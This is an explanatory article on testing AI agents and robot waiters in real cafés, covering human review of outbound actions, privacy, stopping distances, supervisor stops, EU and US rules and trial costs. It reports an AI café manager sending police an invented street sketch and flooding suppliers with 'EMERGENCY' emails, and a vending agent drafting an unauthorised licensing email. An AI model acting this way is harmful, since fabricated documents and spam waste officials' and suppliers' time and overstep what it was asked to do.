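In May 2026 Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, raised the same issue about the Stockholm café, objecting to how its AI manager, Mona, had treated people outside the café. The police had to send back Mona's application for outdoor seating because it included an invented sketch of the street. When Mona made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison does not think it ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people". He proposes that experimenters have their own staff check any outbound action that affects others.

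Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site, thought Willison was exaggerating. They argued that a supplier can charge for changes or drop a bad client, and that many small businesses send the police plans that need correcting. This is a reasonable answer for the suppliers, who were selling real goods to a real café, but less so for the police, who cannot drop an applicant. Another commenter pointed out that such exchanges used to take time and effort from both sides and now take it from only one. That seems to be the strongest argument for Willison's position, because each bad sketch wastes a few minutes of an official's day and software can send a thousand of them for very little money.

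Andon Labs does not appear to have answered Willison directly. A few days before his post, the company's Hanna Petersson told Euronews (2026) that it wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before this becomes part of ordinary life. The company's profile on the site of its investor, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, is more general: "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

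However, the company had used something close to Willison's remedy before. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes a customer who pretended to have a million dollars and asked a vending-machine agent to find him new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer rejected it before it was sent.

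An AI manager looks better than it is if experimenters count only what happens after a human has approved its actions. Suppose an agent drafts 200 messages, of which 20 are bad. A reviewer blocks 18 of the bad ones and, by mistake, nine of the good ones. Outsiders then receive 173 messages, of which 171, or 99%, are good, although only 90% of the agent's drafts were. To measure the agent's own performance, experimenters can save every draft before review and score the drafts. Reviewers should only approve or block messages, because a reviewer who rewrites a message or explains what was wrong with it is doing part of the agent's job.

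Evaluators who only score drafts cannot see what would have happened next. An agent that never receives an angry reply from a baker has no chance to apologise and repair the relationship, which is a large part of managing a café. According to Fortune (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told an audience that the café and the shop are messier to run than vending machines because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Willison wants to protect some of these people, but doing so removes part of the difficulty. One compromise is to recruit suppliers who agree to take part and are paid for their time. Public officials are harder to recruit, and reviewing the agent's messages to them before sending seems right, even though it makes the test less realistic.

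Approval also takes time. A two-minute delay hardly matters for an email, but a robot that waited even 20 seconds for permission before each sentence could not hold a conversation. A robot waiter therefore needs rules set in advance on matters such as whom it may approach and how often.

### Cameras, microphones and children

To find a customer who has moved, the robot has to remember something about her, and her face is the obvious choice. Under European data protection law, a face template used to identify someone is biometric data, and a café trial would generally need her explicit consent to create one. Illinois requires companies to get a written release. The customer may well agree, but the software may also have to scan the faces of people who have not consented in order to pick her out of a crowd.

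The organisers could tell the robot to identify her by her coat and table instead of her face. That makes the task harder, especially in winter, when many people may be wearing black. It also makes the comparison with people unfair, because a person steering the robot through the same camera can recognise faces without a template. If people then do better, the rule about faces may explain some of the gap. Blurring every face for both the robot and the person would make the comparison fairer but would also hide where people are looking.

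Microphones pick up conversations at the neighbouring tables. If the robot processed sound as it arrived and stored nothing, the judges could not tell whether it misheard "orange" or understood the word and fetched the wrong bottle. Keeping only the participant's own words would preserve most of what the judges need, but they would lose remarks from other people, such as a neighbour calling out, "She's gone outside."

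Many planners run on a company's servers, so the camera images may leave the building and even the country. Data from tests under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act may leave the EU only with appropriate safeguards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 60*).

Young children cannot give informed consent, so a parent has to agree for them, and researchers usually ask the child as well. If a café trial excludes families, its results provide very little evidence about how a robot would perform around children, who run, crowd round robots and stand where an adult-height sensor may miss them. Organisers could get some evidence from separate sessions with a parent present and a slower robot, provided that they report those sessions separately.

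### Stopping the robot

A robot that carries drinks among people needs a speed limit, because it cannot stop at once. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

Here v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is how hard it brakes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 80 centimetres to stop. At half that speed, it needs about 28 centimetres. Harder braking would shorten the distance but might throw the juice off the tray. At the lower speed, a 60-metre round trip takes two minutes instead of one, so an examiner who wants to measure slow thinking should subtract the time that the speed limit adds.

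Limits on force also protect people, since a weaker push does less harm, but they may leave a robot's arm too weak to open the café's refrigerator. The robot would then be marked as failing to fetch the drink, even though the safety settings made the task impossible. The organisers can check for this beforehand by having a person operate the robot through every step with the limits switched on.

The main international standard for such machines is ISO 13482, from 2014. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, and requires makers to assess and reduce the hazards. ISO has since worked on a revision for service robots more generally. A wheeled robot usually stands still when an emergency stop cuts its power, but a two-legged humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A separate ISO project, 25785-1, deals with robots that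 must actively keep their balance, but it is limited to industrial robots and so doesn't address places like cafés, where most people have no training in how to behave around a robot.

A safety standard reduces the risk, but trials still need a supervisor with a stop button, who can easily distort the result. Customers may ask the supervisor what to say, or notice from the supervisor's face that the robot is about to make a mistake. The supervisor may also hide a failure by quietly moving a chair out of the way, or cause one by pressing the button too early, particularly if the robot loses track of its position or drops the bottle when it stops.

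Suppose a robot delivers 70 of 100 orders, fails 18 and has 12 cut short by the supervisor. Its success rate is 70% if the stops count as failures and about 80% if they are left out, but leaving them out means that dangerous behaviour which forces a stop doesn't lower the robot's score. A better method is for two people to watch the recordings afterwards and decide which stops were necessary. The necessary stops count as failures, and the organisers can report the others separately. Supervisors also differ in how cautious they are, so each should supervise both robots, ideally without knowing which planner is running.

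*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that safety limits also restrict how far a real robot can make up for mistakes by trying again. A café trial should therefore state how many attempts the supervisor will allow, since a more patient supervisor could raise the robot's score by several percentage points.

A small trial with no accidents is weak evidence of safety. If a robot completes n independent orders without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accident rate is about 3/n. After 100 orders without a collision, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or about one collision in 33 orders. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the organisers would need about 30,000 orders without an accident, far more than they need to compare two robots' success rates.

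### The European rules

The AI Act has rules for testing "high-risk" systems outside a laboratory. These are systems it regards as a serious risk to health, safety or rights. Article 60 covers high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and those in several kinds of regulated product. The developer has to submit a testing plan to the national authority, which has 30 days to respond. In countries that accept tacit approval, the plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond in that time. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to another six. Participants must give the informed consent that Article 61 describes.

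The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the list of products that Article 60 covers. A service robot normally counts as machinery. High-risk systems in machines now come under a new *Article 60a*, under which member states *may* allow real-world tests if they first adopt a national framework for them. The framework must include an agreed testing plan and the same consent requirement. A developer therefore has to find out whether the country where it plans to test has adopted one.

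Many café robots would not be high-risk. According to the amendment, AI that only helps users or makes a service more efficient does not perform a safety function. A language model that takes orders should meet that description if a separate, conventional sensor stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it. A robot is more likely to count as high-risk if learned software detects people and decides when to brake. The distinction could be hard to apply to robots in which one network does everything, because nobody can separate the part that takes orders from the part that avoids people.

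| System on trial | Rule on real-world tests | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes orders, and an ordinary sensor stops the robot | Probably neither Article 60 nor 60a | Machine-safety and privacy law still apply |
| Learned software decides when the robot must stop | Probably Article 60a | Depends on a national framework |
| AI manager hires and supervises staff | Article 60, if the test comes before normal use | Applies |

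The amendment also postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay covers one chapter of the Act, and the testing rules in Articles 60 and 61 are in another, so they appear to have applied since 2 August 2026. Oddly, the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed, but a cautious developer would follow the testing rules anyway.

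The EU's machinery law has no AI-specific safety standards yet, according to the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, but the law's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full.

Neither article fits a test of general intelligence very well, because both are meant to let developers check that a product meets the Act's requirements before they sell it or put it to use. The six-month limit also rules out anything like Brooks's test. Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café in April 2026, before the articles applied, and PBS reported that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. The café was still running in November, so a similar trial under Article 60 would already have needed its extension.

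The law also barely addresses bystanders. It requires consent from "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate in the test. A barista hired by an AI manager is probably a subject, but a supplier who gets four emergency emails may not be, so Willison's objection would remain even if a company fully complied with Article 61.

Cooley also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. That may be obvious with a robot waiter, but not if a person is secretly controlling it half the time. The notice suggested earlier, that either a person or a machine may be in control, would probably satisfy the rule without revealing which.

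### The American rules

In the United States, the rules for trials with people depend largely on who funds them. The main federal policy, known as the Common Rule, covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge. A company that uses its own money to test and improve its own robot is normally outside the policy. A company that publishes a benchmark is normally outside it too, as long as no federal money is involved. A university professor running the same trial would probably need approval from the university's ethics board, because many universities review all research with people regardless of who funds it. Some states also go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research with people.

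The Common Rule is more flexible than Article 61 in one respect, because it lets a board waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise and does not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers have to explain the study to people afterwards. A board might waive consent for passers-by who only see the robot go past, but a waiver would be harder to justify for a customer whose voice the robot records.

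A company not covered by the research rules still has to obey privacy, employment and safety law, and an injured customer can sue. But nobody independent has to review its plan before it tests the robot with the public. Companies can choose to pay for an outside ethics review, and readers can check for one when they judge a published trial.

### What a trial might cost

Suppose two robots each serve 43 participants in one café, and every participant orders five times, for a total of 430 orders. If each order takes 15 minutes, including resetting the room, and testing runs six hours a day, the trial takes 18 days, plus two for setup. The builders lend the robots. All prices below are assumptions except the price of model use.

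| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | 20 days at $800 | $16,000 |
| Staff | A supervisor, a host and an engineer, 8 hours a day at $50 an hour each | $24,000 |
| Participants | 86 people for 90 minutes, at $20 an hour | $2,580 |
| Judging | Two judges, 10 minutes per order, at $30 an hour | $4,300 |
| Repairs | Allowance for two robots | $5,000 |
| Ethics review and insurance | Allowance | $4,000 |
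| Model use | 5 million tokens per order | $2,150 |
| **Total** | | **$58,030** |

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb for the price of model use of about a dollar per million tokens. The price is that low because the model had already processed roughly 98% of the tokens, and those cost less.

The total comes to about $135 per order. For comparison, the conversations that Han and colleagues recorded in simulated houses cost a little over $3 each. Staff and venue make up more than two-thirds of the café budget, so the cost depends mainly on how many days the trial lasts:

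- **A crossover design** in which 29 people each try both robots needs 290 orders and 15 days, and costs about $45,000.
- **Ten cafés instead of one** would make the result apply more widely, but each needs its own two days of setting up. The trial then takes 40 days and costs about $98,000.
- **A slow robot** is the most expensive of all. If each order took 75 minutes, about as long as one of GPT-6 Astra's successful toy trials on the humanoid, testing would last 90 days, and venue and staff alone would cost $184,000.

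Published figures for real trials are scarce and often leave out the largest expenses. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports that the café had an initial budget of more than $21,000, much of which went on setup. This was the money Mona had to spend, and it doesn't appear to include pay for the Andon Labs employees who built and watched the system. Staff like these are the biggest expense in the illustrative trial.

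Competitions make testing affordable by dividing these costs. In RoboCup@Home, the teams bring their own robots and engineers, while the organisers provide one shared arena. SciRoc used a working shopping centre, and Amazon supplied the simulator and the customers for its SimBot Challenge. However, the robots also have to share the testing time. If ten robots shared the 430 orders in the budget above, each would get 43. Even with a different customer for every order, the organisers would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference between a robot that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time.
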